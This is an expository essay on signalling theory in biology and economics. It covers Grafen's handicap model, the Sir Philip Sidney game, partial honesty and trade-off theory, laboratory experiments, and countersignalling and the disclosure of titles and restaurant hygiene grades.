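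Smaller lies don't benefit a male either. Increasing his display slightly from any level *a* raises the mating part of ln *w* at the rate −ln *P*(*a*) and lowers the survival part at the rate −ln *q*. The gain exceeds the loss while females underrate him, and the loss exceeds the gain once they overrate him, so he does best when they judge him correctly.

Choosier females make every male above the worst display more. With *r* = 4, the display of the male with *q* = 0.4 rises from 3.69 to 4.25. Displays also depend on the quality of the worst male, because each male has to outdo those just below him by enough that copying him wouldn't benefit them, and they have to do the same with the males below them. At the original *r*, if the worst male had a quality of 0.01 instead of 0.2, the male with *q* = 0.4 would need a display of 6.84. Grafen showed that the numbers of males at each quality make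 no difference, provided that there are no gaps in the range. Similarly, Spence's able workers need as much education to separate themselves from a few less able workers as from many.

Grafen also considered females that do worse when displaying weakens their mate, and so care about his chance of survival after the display. The equilibrium still exists, but with less display. The male with *q* = 0.4 now displays at 3.05, and survival rises with quality across the whole range.

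Grafen's general result does not depend on these formulas. In any stable signalling system where males gain from a higher assessment and better males display more, females must judge quality correctly, since otherwise selection would change how they respond. More display must reduce a male's fitness if the assessment stays the same, or every male would display more. This loss must be greater for worse males, relative to what they gain from a better assessment. Grafen allowed for some cheating, because a few males may lose less fitness from display than is usual for their quality, but the signal must still be right on average.

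He applied the same reasoning to stags that roar at rivals and antelopes that leap in front of lions. He claimed only that biologists could no longer dismiss this explanation as absurd, not that it was the true one in either case.

### Comparison with Spence's model

Spence's model subtracts the cost of education from the worker's wage, whereas Grafen's example multiplies the male's chance of surviving by his mating prospects, because he cannot mate if he dies first.

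In logarithms, Grafen's model has the same form as Spence's. The male maximises *r* ln *p* minus *a* times −ln *q*, which is a reward for being thought good minus a cost proportional to the signal. A unit of display costs 0.92 when *q* = 0.4 and 0.51 when *q* = 0.6, close to the costs of 1 and ½ per unit of education for Spence's two workers. Grafen's example therefore satisfies single crossing in the same way as Spence's, but with a continuous range of types.

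On the original scale, however, the larger display reduces the better male's survival more. Raising the display from 3.69 to 5.44 lowers the survival chance of the male with *q* = 0.6 from 15% to 6%, a loss of 9 percentage points. The male with *q* = 0.4 loses less than 3 points because his chance was already so low. The better male still gains overall, and the other does not, because the better male is much more likely to be alive to benefit from the extra mates. Grafen's general condition therefore compares the cost of display with the benefit of a better assessment, rather than considering cost alone.

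Grafen knew of Spence's work and discussed a later version by John Riley, but he thought that economists and biologists could learn little from each other's models. In a market the buyer pays the seller a price that depends on the signal, whereas a female does not pay a male for his display. This difference affects how well the receiver does but not the sender's decision, and in both models it is the sender's decision that keeps the signal honest. Penn and Számadó reasonably conclude that Grafen underestimated the similarity.

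### How the principle entered the textbooks

Grafen announced that his results vindicated Zahavi's main claims, and the most prominent critics agreed. Penn and Számadó record that Maynard Smith publicly apologised to Zahavi at a Royal Society meeting. Dawkins, who had read Grafen's work before publication, withdrew his objection in the 1989 edition of *The Selfish Gene*.

Maynard Smith explained his change of mind in another part of the 1997 interview, Web of Stories' *How Alan Grafen proves Zahavi's Handicap principle in sexual selection*. He compared Grafen's male to a suitor buying a ring from a jeweller who charges poor men more. His own model had failed, he said, because the handicap harmed strong and weak males equally. His memory was not quite right, since the 1976 simulations had included cases in which the tail harmed weak males more. But males in those simulations could not adjust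 their tails to their strength. A male with the gene grew a long tail whether he was strong or weak, and Grafen agreed that display would not spread under that restriction.

The model appealed to biologists partly because it seemed to show that any signal of quality between parties with conflicting interests had to be a handicap, whether the receiver was a mate, a rival or a predator. Grafen also put the argument in a few sentences of plain English, which he thought were as convincing as the mathematics. Most textbooks on animal behaviour came to include the principle, according to Penn and Számadó, and anthropologists used it to explain generosity, monuments and religious rituals. Penn and Számadó think that Grafen misread his own equations, and that tests on animals have never clearly confirmed the principle.

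Grafen's work also left Maynard Smith's original question open. In a companion paper, Grafen built a genetic model of mate choice in which a male's quality came from his environment and females gained by having more young with a better male. Penn and Számadó point out that such a model cannot show whether good genes for the offspring would make up for sons inheriting a costly ornament.

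## Whether honest signals have to be costly

Grafen concluded from his model that any trait that signals quality "must be a handicap". But the cost of cheating keeps males in that model honest, and it does not determine the cost to an honest male. Biologists have since shown that the cost to honest males at equilibrium can be close to zero, or even negative.

### Cheap honesty and expensive lies

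*Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language* (Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom, 2001) starts with an extreme case. An animal can signal its true quality, or any lower one, at no cost, but signalling a higher one kills it. Every animal would like others to overrate it, yet they all signal their true quality and incur no cost.

Real costs are unlikely to jump like this, but smooth ones can come as close to free honesty as one likes. Suppose that a male gains *s* when females take him for quality *s*, and that sending this signal costs a male of quality *q* an amount (*q*/*n*)(*s*/*q*)^*n*. The number *n*, which is greater than 1, sets how sharply the cost rises around his true quality. A little more signal always brings him gains at a rate of 1. It costs him (*s*/*q*)^(*n*−1), which is below 1 until he reaches his true quality and above 1 after that. He therefore signals honestly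 whatever *n* is, and pays *q*/*n*. For a male with *q* = 0.5:

| *n* | Cost of the honest signal, 0.5 | Cost of signalling 0.6 | Net loss from signalling 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| 20 | 0.025 | 0.96 | 0.83 |

As *n* rises, the cost of honest signals falls and the cost of cheating increases. Honesty requires only that the slope of the cost function at a male's true quality match the gain from a slightly better assessment. His total cost also depends on the slopes at all lower signals, which can be nearly flat. If they are, the cost must rise abruptly near the true quality. Lachmann and colleagues showed that a limit on how abruptly it can rise also sets a minimum cost for honest senders.

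*A general signalling theory* (Számadó, Zachar and Penn, 2025) traces the result to Peter Hurd, who in 1995 studied games in which senders choose from a short list of signals. The result is easier to see in these games because they don't require considering slopes. An honest signal can be free as long as the same signal would cost a liar more than the lie would gain.

Honest signals in nature may still be costly, because the cost of a signal often can't depend on the sender's quality in the way that free honest signals require. If the main risk of begging is that a predator hears the chick, hungry and full chicks face the same risk, so a risk high enough to deter a full chick also falls on a hungry one.

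Lachmann and colleagues expect signals to cost little when receivers can check them. A male sparrow's black bib shows how well he fights and costs almost nothing to grow. A rival who doubts it can test it by approaching or starting a fight, and birds with exaggerated bibs get attacked. A peahen cannot check a male's genes until long after she has mated, so the cost of cheating has to come from growing and carrying his train.

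Costs that receivers impose depend on the signal the receiver thinks it saw, so a misreading can harm an honest sender. If sparrows often misread bibs, honest birds will get into costly fights, so selection should favour clear markings. But these costs may last longer than the costs of producing a display. Senders evolve less costly ways to produce a display, which can undermine its honesty, but they cannot make their rivals' attacks less costly. Lachmann and colleagues apply the same reasoning to human language, where words cost almost nothing to produce and other people punish liars.

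### The Sir Philip Sidney game

How costly a signal must be to stay honest also depends on how far the two sides' interests conflict. Maynard Smith published a simple model of this in 1991, the Sir Philip Sidney game, named after the Elizabethan soldier and poet who, as he lay dying, supposedly gave his water to a man whose need was greater.

A parent has some food, and its chick is either needy or healthy. Only the chick knows which. It can beg, at a cost of *c*, or stay silent. If the parent gives up the food, it loses *d*, while a needy chick gains *a* and a healthy one gains a smaller amount, *b*. The two share genes, so each weights the other's gains and losses by their relatedness, *r*.

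Consider the parent first. Feeding a needy chick is worth *ra* to it and feeding a healthy one is worth *rb*, so it wants to feed only the needy if

*rb* ≤ *d* ≤ *ra*.

Now suppose that the parent feeds any chick that begs. A needy chick that begs gains *a*, pays *c* and suffers *rd* from its parent's loss. It begs if *a* − *c* − *rd* is at least zero. A healthy chick stays silent if *b* − *c* − *rd* is no more than zero. Begging is therefore honest if

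*b* − *rd* ≤ *c* ≤ *a* − *rd*.

Let *r* = 0.5, *a* = 0.8 and *d* = 0.3. The chick's share of its parent's loss is then 0.15. If *b* = 0.3, a healthy chick would gain 0.15 by lying if begging had no cost, so begging must cost at least 0.15 to keep it honest. Needy chicks will still beg if the cost is as high as 0.65. If *b* = 0.1, a healthy chick would lose 0.05 by lying even if begging had no cost, because the food is worth less to it than its share of the parent's loss. The signal then doesn't need a cost, since parent and chick agree about who should eat.

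The needy chick bears a cost of 0.15 in the first case only because the game sets the same cost for every chick. If begging cost healthy chicks 0.15 and needy ones nothing, it would be just as honest, and the needy chicks that beg would bear no cost. Számadó, Czégel and Zachar (2019) point out in *One problem, too many solutions* that a well-known prediction that honest begging must be costly is valid only if the cost of begging does not depend on the chick's condition.

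Free begging can also carry some information when interests partly conflict. In *Signalling Among Relatives. III. Talk is cheap*, Bergstrom and Lachmann (1998) showed that honest signals can be free in the Sidney game under very general conditions. One way is for chicks with different needs to make the same call. Suppose a chick's gain from the food is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and *d* = 0.28. A chick wants the food if its gain is above 0.14, but the parent prefers to feed it only if its gain is above 0.56. If every chick above 0.14 makes the same free call, callers gain 0.57 on average, which is just above the parent's threshold, so the parent feeds them all. The parent can't tell which callers are desperate, but it no longer wastes food on the chicks that need it least.

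Honest, costly begging may leave a family worse off than no begging at all. Quanta Magazine (2013) describes a 1997 result by Carl Bergstrom and his colleagues, who found that honesty can require a cost so high that both sides would do better without the signal. Kane and Zollman say more cautiously that this happens in some cases, which fits the numbers above. The payoffs here are for *b* = 0.3 and *c* = 0.15, the lowest cost that keeps begging honest, and are measured against a family with no begging and no feeding. If 80% of chicks are needy, honest begging is worth 0.40 to the average chick and 0.02 to the parent. Without begging, the parent would feed every chick, which is worth 0.55 to the average chick and 0.05 to the parent. If only 20% are needy, the parent would feed none of them without begging, so honest begging helps both sides, although the parent gains only 0.005.

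### Signals too cheap for full honesty

Suppose that begging costs only 0.05, with *b* = 0.3 and one chick in five needy. A healthy chick that got the food by begging would net 0.3 − 0.15 − 0.05 = 0.10, so begging could not stay fully honest. But if every chick begged, the average beggar would gain only 0.40 from the food. That gain is worth 0.20 to the parent, less than the 0.30 it gives up, so the parent would stop responding to begging.

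Kevin Zollman, Bergstrom and Simon Huttegger studied cases like this in 2013 and found the partly honest hybrid equilibrium mentioned earlier, in which the healthy chicks and the parent both randomise. Each side's randomising leaves the other indifferent between its options, and these two conditions determine both probabilities.

1. The parent randomises only if feeding a begging chick is worth exactly what it costs. If a share *x* of begging chicks are needy, this means that *r*[*xa* + (1 − *x*)*b*] = *d*, so *x* = (*d* − *rb*) / (*r*(*a* − *b*)). Here that is 0.15 / 0.25 = 0.6.
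2. If a share *p* of all chicks are needy and always beg, while a healthy chick begs with probability *h*, then *x* = *p* / (*p* + *h*(1 − *p*)). Solving for *h* gives *p*(1 − *x*) / ((1 − *p*)*x*), or 0.08 / 0.48, which is one in six.
3. A healthy chick randomises only if begging gains it nothing on average. If the parent feeds a begging chick with probability *g*, then *g*(*b* − *rd*) = *c*, so *g* = *c* / (*b* − *rd*). Here that is 0.05 / 0.15, or one in three.

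Of the 150 chicks, all 30 needy ones beg, and so do 20 of the 120 healthy ones. The parent feeds about a third of the 50 that beg. A needy chick still nets 0.17 on average, so it keeps begging.

The cost of begging does not appear in the formula for *h*, so lowering it does not lead to more lying in this equilibrium, but it does make the parent respond less often. As the cost approaches zero, the parent stops feeding. As it approaches 0.15, the parent feeds almost every chick that begs, though one healthy chick in six still lies.

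Quanta Magazine says partial honesty solves the problem of excessive cost and explains how evolution could produce an informative signal. In this example, it only eases the cost problem. The parent is indifferent between feeding and ignoring a begging chick, so it gains nothing from the information but still bears half of the 0.05 cost of its chick's begging. The parent would be slightly better off if no chick ever begged.

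The case for the evolutionary part of the claim is stronger. Kane and Zollman generated 1,000 random versions of the Sidney game in which full honesty was an equilibrium. They started each game from 1,000 random mixtures of strategies and let more successful strategies become more common over 10,000 generations. In almost half of the games, hardly any starting mixtures led to honest begging, and honest begging was generally less likely to evolve when begging cost more. In a second set of games, where begging cost too little for full honesty, populations reached the partly honest equilibrium much more often.

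They then gave each chick a choice between a low-cost signal and a high-cost one, so that both outcomes were possible in the same population. Partial honesty was the more likely outcome in the vast majority of games. Full honesty did better only when both signals had very low costs. The random games are not a sample of real species, and the simulations left out mutation and chance. Still, Maynard Smith designed the Sidney game to illustrate the handicap principle, so it should have favoured that principle. Wagner (2013), in *The Dynamics of Costly Signaling*, similarly found that separation was unlikely to emerge in Spence's model of education under two models of how behaviour changes.

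Partial honesty is hard to recognise in the field because it can look like full honesty with noisy data. Kane and Zollman suggest checking whether healthy young differ in how often they signal and whether parents differ in how often they respond. Supporters of the handicap principle also expect some lying, and *Dishonesty and the handicap principle* (1993) concludes that signallers will almost never be perfectly honest.

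### Trade-offs in place of costs

If honest signals can be free, one may ask whether they can even be profitable in themselves. Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, worked out the general form of the functions that keep senders honest when quality varies continuously. Let *B*(*z*) be the sender's benefit from getting an amount *z* of what the receiver has to give, and let *ẑ* be the amount the receiver wants to give a sender of quality *q*. A sender who could get any amount just by asking would usually ask for more than *ẑ*. Something must therefore change its payoff by an amount *T*, which depends on what it asks for:

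*T*(*q*, *z*) = *D*(*q*) − *B*′(*ẑ*)(*z* − *ẑ*) − (½*B*″(*ẑ*) + ε)(*z* − *ẑ*)² + …

The second term cancels the slope of the benefit at *ẑ*, so the sender no longer gains by asking for slightly more. The third term, with ε above zero, makes the total fall on either side of *ẑ*. An honest sender asks for exactly *ẑ*, which makes both terms zero and leaves it with *D*(*q*). Honesty places no restriction on *D*(*q*), which can be negative, zero or positive. The signal is costly if *D*(*q*) is negative, and if it is positive, the sender would benefit from the signal even if nobody responded.

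For example, let *B*(*z*) = *z*, *ẑ* = *q* and ε = 1. The sender's total payoff is then *q* + *D*(*q*) − (*z* − *q*)², which is highest at *z* = *q* whatever *D*(*q*) is. If *D*(*q*) = 0, a sender that asks for 0.1 too much gains 0.1 but incurs a cost of 0.11, while one that asks for 0.1 too little loses 0.1 and gets back only 0.09.

The last figure shows a case that earlier models ruled out, in which a sender can gain something from a small signal even before anyone responds. Grafen and others assumed that the worst senders bear no cost and that costs rise steadily from there, so every better sender must bear some cost. Számadó and colleagues accept that these assumptions may be realistic for some animals, but they object that Grafen presented a result of his assumptions as a general law. Their own model does not determine how strong the signal will be, and it cannot show whether a population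 would ever reach an honest equilibrium.

In their 2025 article, Számadó and colleagues generalise this into what they call signalling trade-off theory. An animal faces a trade-off when it cannot increase one thing, such as matings, without reducing another, such as survival. The same investment in a signal brings more fitness to an animal in good condition than to one in poor condition, so the two invest different amounts and the signal reveals their condition. In the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *Why are some animal and human signals honest while others are deceptive*, István Zachar suggests asking what someone would have to give up to fake a signal, instead of how costly the signal is.

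The theory also predicts where deception should occur. If an edible butterfly and a toxic one face the same trade-off in producing a wing pattern, both can produce it, so predators can't rely on it as a sign of toxicity. Animals close to death have little future to protect, so even those in poor condition may put everything into display. Many studies, though not all, have found this last burst of investment.

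Much of this restates single crossing and Grafen's general version of it. The theory adds the full range of possible equilibrium costs and a link to research on how animals divide their resources over a lifetime. Számadó and colleagues go too far in calling differential trade-offs both necessary and sufficient for honesty when interests conflict. Such trade-offs are not sufficient in the Sidney game with *c* = 0.05, where needy chicks gain more from begging than healthy ones do, yet one healthy chick in six still lies. The difference between the types must also be large enough, relative to the signal's cost, to make lying unprofitable.

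### An experiment with students

Számadó, Samu and Takács (2022), in *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling*, tested which of the two costs matters in practice by varying them separately in a laboratory game with 196 students in Budapest. In each round, the computer made half of the students senders of high or low quality and the other half receivers. Each sender chose one of two abstract symbols to send, and the receiver then decided whether to give the sender a resource. A sender earned 1,200 forints by getting the resource. A receiver earned the same amount by giving it to a high-quality sender or refusing it to a low-quality one.

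There were nine versions of the game, and each group played three of them for 20 rounds apiece. In one third of the versions a high-quality sender paid 100 forints for the high signal, in another third it was free, and in the rest she received 100 for sending it. Independently of this, the experimenters varied how much more the high signal cost than the low one:

- nothing, for either type;
- 1,500 forints, for both types;
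- 1,500 forints for low-quality senders but only 200 for high-quality ones.

Senders should be honest only under the last arrangement. A low-quality sender who lied successfully would lose 300 forints overall, while a high-quality sender would gain 1,000 by sending the high signal.

| | Honest signals | Responses that followed the signal | Correct decisions by receivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-quality sender receives 100 | 59% | 56% | 55% |
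| High signal is free for her | 57% | 55% | 53% |
| She pays 100 | 60% | 57% | 52% |
| No difference between signals | 49% | 50% | 48% |
| Same difference for both types | 56% | 51% | 52% |
| Larger difference for low quality | 71% | 66% | 58% |

The price honest senders paid had no statistically significant effect on any of the three measures, but the difference in price between the types affected all of them. Where the types faced different prices, players also became more honest with practice. By the last rounds, about 65% of high-quality senders used the high signal, and more than 90% of low-quality senders used the low one.

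This is good evidence that people can signal honestly without paying for it. It is weaker evidence that the size of the equilibrium cost is irrelevant, because that cost varied by only 200 forints, a sixth of the prize. The experiment also tested a crude version of the handicap principle, in which a cost to honest senders is enough by itself to keep signals honest. Spence and Grafen would both have predicted that this version would fail.

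Even under the best conditions, receivers were right only 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some senders also tried to be honest when it didn't pay. When the high signal cost both types an extra 1,500 forints, more than anyone could win, high-quality senders still used it more often than low-quality ones. Számadó and colleagues suggest that players may have favoured honesty because they kept changing roles and were often receivers themselves. People may also dislike lying. Számadó and colleagues also mention a 2020 experiment by Rubin and colleagues in which players with conflicting interests developed partly informative signals.

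### Evidence from animals

The peacock's train is the most famous supposed handicap, but studies published in 2014 and 2016 found that it was not much of a burden in flight or on the ground. Számadó and colleagues also cite evidence that males with longer trains take off faster.

These findings count against the idea that honest males lose much mobility because of their trains. They do not show that the train does no harm, because the males differ in more than their trains. People with big houses often have big cars too, because they have more money, even though money spent on a house can't be spent on a car. Similarly, a strong peacock may grow a longer train than a weak one and still take off faster. In Grafen's own example, the best males display the most and are also the most likely to survive. To measure the cost of cheating, an experimenter would have to give weak males the trains of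 strong ones and see what happened to them.

Malte Andersson did something closer to this in 1982, when he altered the tail lengths of male widowbirds. Males with lengthened tails attracted more mates. Számadó and colleagues argue that this directly contradicts the handicap principle, because it shows that a long tail is a profitable investment and not a waste. Their claim is too strong, since Zahavi also thought that males gained mates by their ornaments. Lengthening a male's tail in effect forces him to signal dishonestly, and the experiment measured what males gained from this. It would be a test of honesty only if it also measured what they lost in survival or later breeding, and whether weak males lost more than strong ones.

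A similar problem affects research on begging. Several studies have found that begging takes nestlings little energy, and Kane and Zollman list other low-cost signals, including the crowing of roosters and the displays of bowerbirds. They also cite a study of begging and predation as an example of high signal cost. A chick may spend hardly any energy on calling and still risk its life, so measuring energy alone does not establish the fitness cost of begging. The required cost in the Sidney game is *b* − *rd*, so judging whether a measured cost is too low also requires measuring what the food is worth to a healthy chick and its parent.

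The evidence that receivers punish liars is thin too. Lachmann and colleagues themselves describe the sparrow's bib as a contentious example. According to Fraser (2011), in *Costly signalling theories*, William Searcy and Stephen Nowicki wrote in 2005 that they knew of no documented case of animals attacking individuals they recognised as habitual deceivers. Social life can make lying costly in other ways, however. *Honesty through repeated interactions* (Rich and Zollman, 2015) showed that repeated encounters between the same individuals can create a cost of cheating in the Sidney game.

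Field studies have therefore weakened the claim that honest signals are wasteful more than the claim that lying is costly. Számadó and colleagues say that decades of research have produced no unambiguous evidence for the first claim. Few studies have tested the second directly, because that requires making animals of different quality lie and tracking the consequences for each.

### What counts as a handicap

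The dispute is partly about words. Economists call a signal costly if the sender's payoff includes a cost term, whereas biologists often use "costly signalling" as another name for the handicap principle. Számadó and colleagues think this difference has misled biologists into thinking that economic models support Zahavi, and they would like biologists to drop both terms.

Other biologists keep the terms but apply them to the cost of cheating. Jay Biernaskie and colleagues wrote in 2014 that costly signalling theory is fundamentally about the potential cost of faking a signal, and they included honest signals that cost almost nothing. In 2025, Falk and colleagues used "handicap mechanisms" to mean any differences in the costs or benefits of a signal that keep it honest.

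Fraser defends a similarly broad definition in response to Maynard Smith and David Harper, who in 2003 defined a handicap as a signal that is reliable because it costs more than is needed to convey the message. They excluded signals that stay honest because receivers punish liars. Honest senders may incur no cost in such a system, they argued, and the real puzzle is why a receiver would bother to punish.

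Fraser replies that Maynard Smith and Harper were inconsistent. Fulmars are seabirds that display by facing each other breast to breast over food, risking injury if the rival attacks. Maynard Smith and Harper did count that risk as a cost of the signal, even though it comes from the receiver's response, just as punishment does. Fraser agrees that punishment needs an explanation, because the punisher bears a cost that benefits others, but he treats that as a separate question. He takes the central idea of costly signalling to be that animals can deceive one another but do not benefit from it.

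*The handicap principle is an artifact* (2015) challenges another distinction in this literature, between signals that nobody can fake and those that are merely costly to fake. It treats the distinction as a product of the models biologists happened to use, and argues that cost is only one of several things that prevent deception, and probably not the most important.

Even with the changed definition, not all of Zahavi's claims hold. Penn and Számadó report that he believed his principle applied to all communication, including signals between the cells of a single body. Fraser and Biernaskie also drop his requirement that signals be wasteful. They keep the older vocabulary, but on the main question of what makes signals honest, they are closer to Számadó than to Zahavi.

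## Hiding good qualities from a judge or partner

Some senders can prove how good they are, as a restaurant can with its inspection report or a graduate with her diploma, so they don't need a costly signal. Unlike the education in Spence's model, such proof cannot be produced by a sender who lacks the quality. But some senders who could prove a good quality don't mention it. Donors give anonymously, professors leave out their titles, and restaurants with top hygiene grades decline to post them. This is puzzling because anyone with good news would seem to gain by showing it, and by a well-known argument even those with mediocre news should do the same.

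### The unravelling argument

Suppose inspectors score restaurants from 1 to 5, each score is equally common, and a restaurant earns more the better diners think it is. If no restaurant posts its score, diners expect a 3, so restaurants with a 4 or a 5 gain by posting. Once they do, the silent restaurants average 2, so those with a 3 post as well. The rest now average 1.5, so those with a 2 also post. Only restaurants with a 1 have no reason to post, so diners can treat silence as proof of the lowest score.

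Economists worked out this argument, which they call unravelling, around 1980. If it always held, governments would never need to force firms to disclose their quality. But firms often don't disclose it, and why they don't is one of the main questions in Dranove and Jin's 2010 review, *Quality Disclosure and Certification*.

The argument depends on several assumptions. Posting must be free. If it cost as much as 0.8 points of reputation are worth to a restaurant, those with a 2 would stay silent, because posting would gain them only 0.5 points. Diners must also know that every restaurant has a score, since otherwise one with a 1 could pass for one that nobody had inspected. They must notice silence and draw the right conclusion from it. If any of these assumptions fails, only the restaurants with the lowest scores stay silent.

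Explaining why the best restaurants might keep quiet requires a different change to the example. It assumes that diners know only what a restaurant posts, but real diners also hear from friends who have eaten there.

### Countersignalling

Feltovich, Harbaugh and To (2002), in *Too cool for school?*, built a model in which the receiver has a second source of information, using a job interview as their example. Low, middle and high applicants are worth 400, 700 and 900 to the employer, and there are as many low applicants as high ones. Middle and high applicants all had good grades and can mention them at no cost. Low applicants had poor grades and could lie about them, but the risk of getting caught would cost them at least 300.

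The employer will also hear from each applicant's former boss. High applicants can count on a good reference, low applicants expect a bad one, and middle applicants have an even chance of either. Suppose the employer believes that only middle applicants mention their grades. He then pays 700 to anyone who mentions them. He assumes that an applicant who doesn't mention grades is a high type if the reference is good and a low type if it is bad.

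| Applicant | Pay after mentioning grades | Expected pay after silence |
|---|---|---|
| High | 700 | 900 |
| Middle | 700 | (900 + 400) / 2 = 650 |
| Low | 700, less at least 300 for lying | 400 |

Middle applicants therefore mention their grades and the others don't, as the employer expected. High types are countersignalling, which means leaving out a signal that middle types send. They don't need to mention good grades to prove they aren't low types, because their references will prove it. The employer can read their silence as confidence because silence is too risky for a middle applicant, who might get a bad reference and look like a low type.

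Feltovich and colleagues kept single crossing in the general version of their model, so signals cost high types less than middle types. But high types also gain less from signalling, because they do well without it. In the example, mentioning grades raises a middle applicant's expected pay by 50 and lowers a high applicant's by 200. High applicants would not mention good grades even if doing so brought them almost 200 in other benefits.

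Silence can still be the better choice for a high applicant when some references are wrong. If a quarter of the references for high and low applicants are wrong, a silent applicant is worth 775 on average with a good reference and 525 with a bad one. A high applicant can then expect 712.5 from silence, slightly more than the 700 she would get by mentioning her grades. Once more than about 28% of these references are wrong, she does better to mention her grades.

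The applicant must also be uncertain about what the employer will learn. If both had already read the reference, it would simply change the employer's starting belief, and the standard signalling model would then apply.

When senders can choose from a range of signals, the high types in a countersignalling equilibrium send the same signal as the low types. If the high types had their own signal and it was less costly than the middle types' signal, the middle types would switch to it. Sharing a signal with the low types deters the middle types, who would risk being mistaken for low types if they sent it too.

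Feltovich and colleagues compared the countersignalling equilibrium that requires the least signalling with the Riley outcome, in which each type sends a different signal. They found that all three types do better under countersignalling whenever that equilibrium passes the intuitive criterion. High types no longer have to signal, and low types gain a chance of passing for high ones. Because this chance makes staying silent more attractive to low types, middle types can deter them from imitating with a smaller signal. The employer, however, learns less about each sender's type.

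### Why a dearer signal can bring high types back

In the interview example, raising the cost of a signal can make high types start using it, even though a signal usually becomes less common as its cost rises. Middle applicants gain 50 from mentioning their grades, so they do it only if getting those grades costs no more than 50. Above that, they prefer to stay silent and rely on the reference, so silence no longer separates high applicants from middle ones.

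Suppose that half the applicants are middle types, a quarter are high and a quarter are low. The school makes its courses harder, so that good grades cost a middle applicant 300 and a low one 400, while high applicants still get them easily. There is now an equilibrium in which only high applicants have good grades and mention them.

- A high applicant gets 900 by mentioning her grades. If she said nothing, the employer would see a good reference and take her for a middle type, worth 700.
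- A silent middle applicant gets 700 with a good reference. With a bad one he gets 550, because half of the silent applicants with bad references are low types. His average of 625 beats the 600 he would net by getting good grades.
- A silent low applicant gets 550, which is more than the 500 he would net by getting good grades.

Feltovich and colleagues suggest that a harder assignment can lead able students to complete work they would otherwise consider beneath them.

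### A laboratory test

To find out whether people can learn to countersignal, Feltovich and colleagues ran an experiment in 1995, mainly with undergraduates at the University of Pittsburgh. In each round, slips of paper assigned players their types: four high, eight middle and four low, with the same productivities as in the example. Each player chose a good or a bad grade. A good grade cost a low type 350 points and a middle type 25, and earned a high type 25. Each player then broke a seal to reveal a test result, pass or fail. A computer paid everyone the average productivity of the players with the same grade and test result.

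The game had two versions, each run in four sessions. In the first, every type had a 50% chance of passing the test, so passing gave no information about a player's type, and the only equilibrium was for high and middle types to choose good grades. In the second, high types always passed, low types always failed and middle types passed half the time. High types should have chosen bad grades in this version, even though that meant losing the bonus.

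| Share choosing a good grade | Rounds 1–3 | Rounds 10–12 | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Uninformative test* | | | |
| High | 98% | 95% | 100% |
| Middle | 77% | 95% | 100% |
| Low | 25% | 23% | 0% |
| *Informative test* | | | |
| High | 98% | 56% | 0% |
| Middle | 80% | 75% | 100% |
| Low | 13% | 4% | 0% |

High types began by choosing good grades in both games. With the informative test, they gradually shifted toward bad grades, which 9 of the 16 chose in the last round. By the end, high types' choices in the two games differed by a statistically significant amount.

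The learning was slow partly because the first high type to stop choosing good grades often lost by switching. If the other three high types kept choosing good grades, a lone switcher gained only when at least seven of the eight middle types also chose them, which happened in 18 of the 48 rounds. Each switch made the next one more attractive, and over a whole session, high types chose good grades 58% of the time in one group and 96% in another.

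The experiment gives good evidence that a second source of information makes high types signal less. The evidence that they signalled less than middle types in the same game is weaker, because that difference could have arisen by chance (*p* was about 0.12 in the last round). The computer also drew the correct conclusion from every combination of grade and test result, whereas a human employer might have taken a bad grade at face value.

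### Why good news can look bad

*False Modesty* (Harbaugh and To, 2018) revisits the unravelling argument, keeping the assumption that proof is free but giving the receiver some private information. In one example, quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and any sender above 0.4 can prove it. The senders could be restaurants with a hygiene certificate as proof, and the receivers could be diners who hear about them from friends. A restaurant of quality *q* gets a favourable report with probability *q* and an unfavourable one otherwise.

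If no restaurant ever posts its certificate, a diner estimates quality at 2/3 after a favourable report and 1/3 after an unfavourable one. A restaurant can therefore expect an average estimate of

*q* × 2/3 + (1 − *q*) × 1/3 = 1/3 + *q*/3.

This comes to 0.63 for a restaurant of quality 0.9, but only 0.47 for one that barely meets the standard. The lower-quality restaurant has more to gain from posting, so if a restaurant unexpectedly posts its certificate, diners have reason to suspect that it barely qualified. If they put its quality at 0.4, no restaurant gains by posting, so none do, and diners never see evidence against their suspicion. The intuitive criterion doesn't rule out this suspicion, because any restaurant would gain by posting if diners then believed it was the best one.

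Full disclosure is also an equilibrium here. If diners expect every restaurant with a certificate to post it, they will assume that a restaurant that posts nothing has none. Whether boasting looks bad can therefore depend on local custom. Harbaugh and To mention that German professionals traditionally use their full titles while English ones are more reserved, and that English doctors go from "Dr" back to "Mr" when they join the Royal College of Surgeons.

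Restaurants won't hide a certificate that is hard enough to get. If the standard is above 0.5, a restaurant that barely met it would post even if diners assumed the worst about any restaurant that posted. Finer grades have a similar effect. If restaurants above 0.6 get an A and those between 0.4 and 0.6 get a B, the A restaurants post their grade. A silent restaurant is then at best a B. Since a B is good news among the remaining restaurants, the B restaurants post too.

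### Academic titles and hygiene grades

Harbaugh and To tested their model on economists' use of "Dr", "Professor" and "PhD". In the summer of 2004 they listed the permanent faculty, all of whom had doctorates, of 26 economics departments at California's public universities. They phoned at odd hours and on holidays to hear the voicemail greetings, and looked up course syllabi online.

| Used a title | Universities with a doctoral programme | Universities without one |
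|---|---|---|
| In voicemail greeting | 6 of 128 (5%) | 33 of 121 (27%) |
| On syllabus | 1 of 124 (1%) | 29 of 70 (41%) |

The model predicts this difference, because a doctorate is less impressive where everyone expects it. The university system estimated that about 98% of faculty at the doctoral universities had a doctorate or the highest degree in their field. At the others, about 80% of full-time staff and 25% of part-time staff did.

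A simpler explanation is that people leave out a title when it tells students nothing new. That would not explain why some professors called themselves "instructor" on their syllabi, which suggests they were avoiding the title. But departments may also have different customs, and the study did not measure what students thought of either practice. It also compared people with different public reputations, not people who privately knew they were better or worse than their colleagues. It therefore supports the general claim about expectations more than countersignalling.

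Restaurants in Maricopa County, Arizona, provide a closer test. Starting in October 2011, inspectors making unannounced visits asked managers whether they wanted their restaurant to receive a letter grade, which the county would post on its website. Bederson, Jin and colleagues (2016), in *Incomplete Disclosure*, collected the results of about 65,000 routine inspections under this system. The county published the detailed findings whether or not a restaurant accepted a grade, so the researchers could work out what grades the restaurants that declined would have received.

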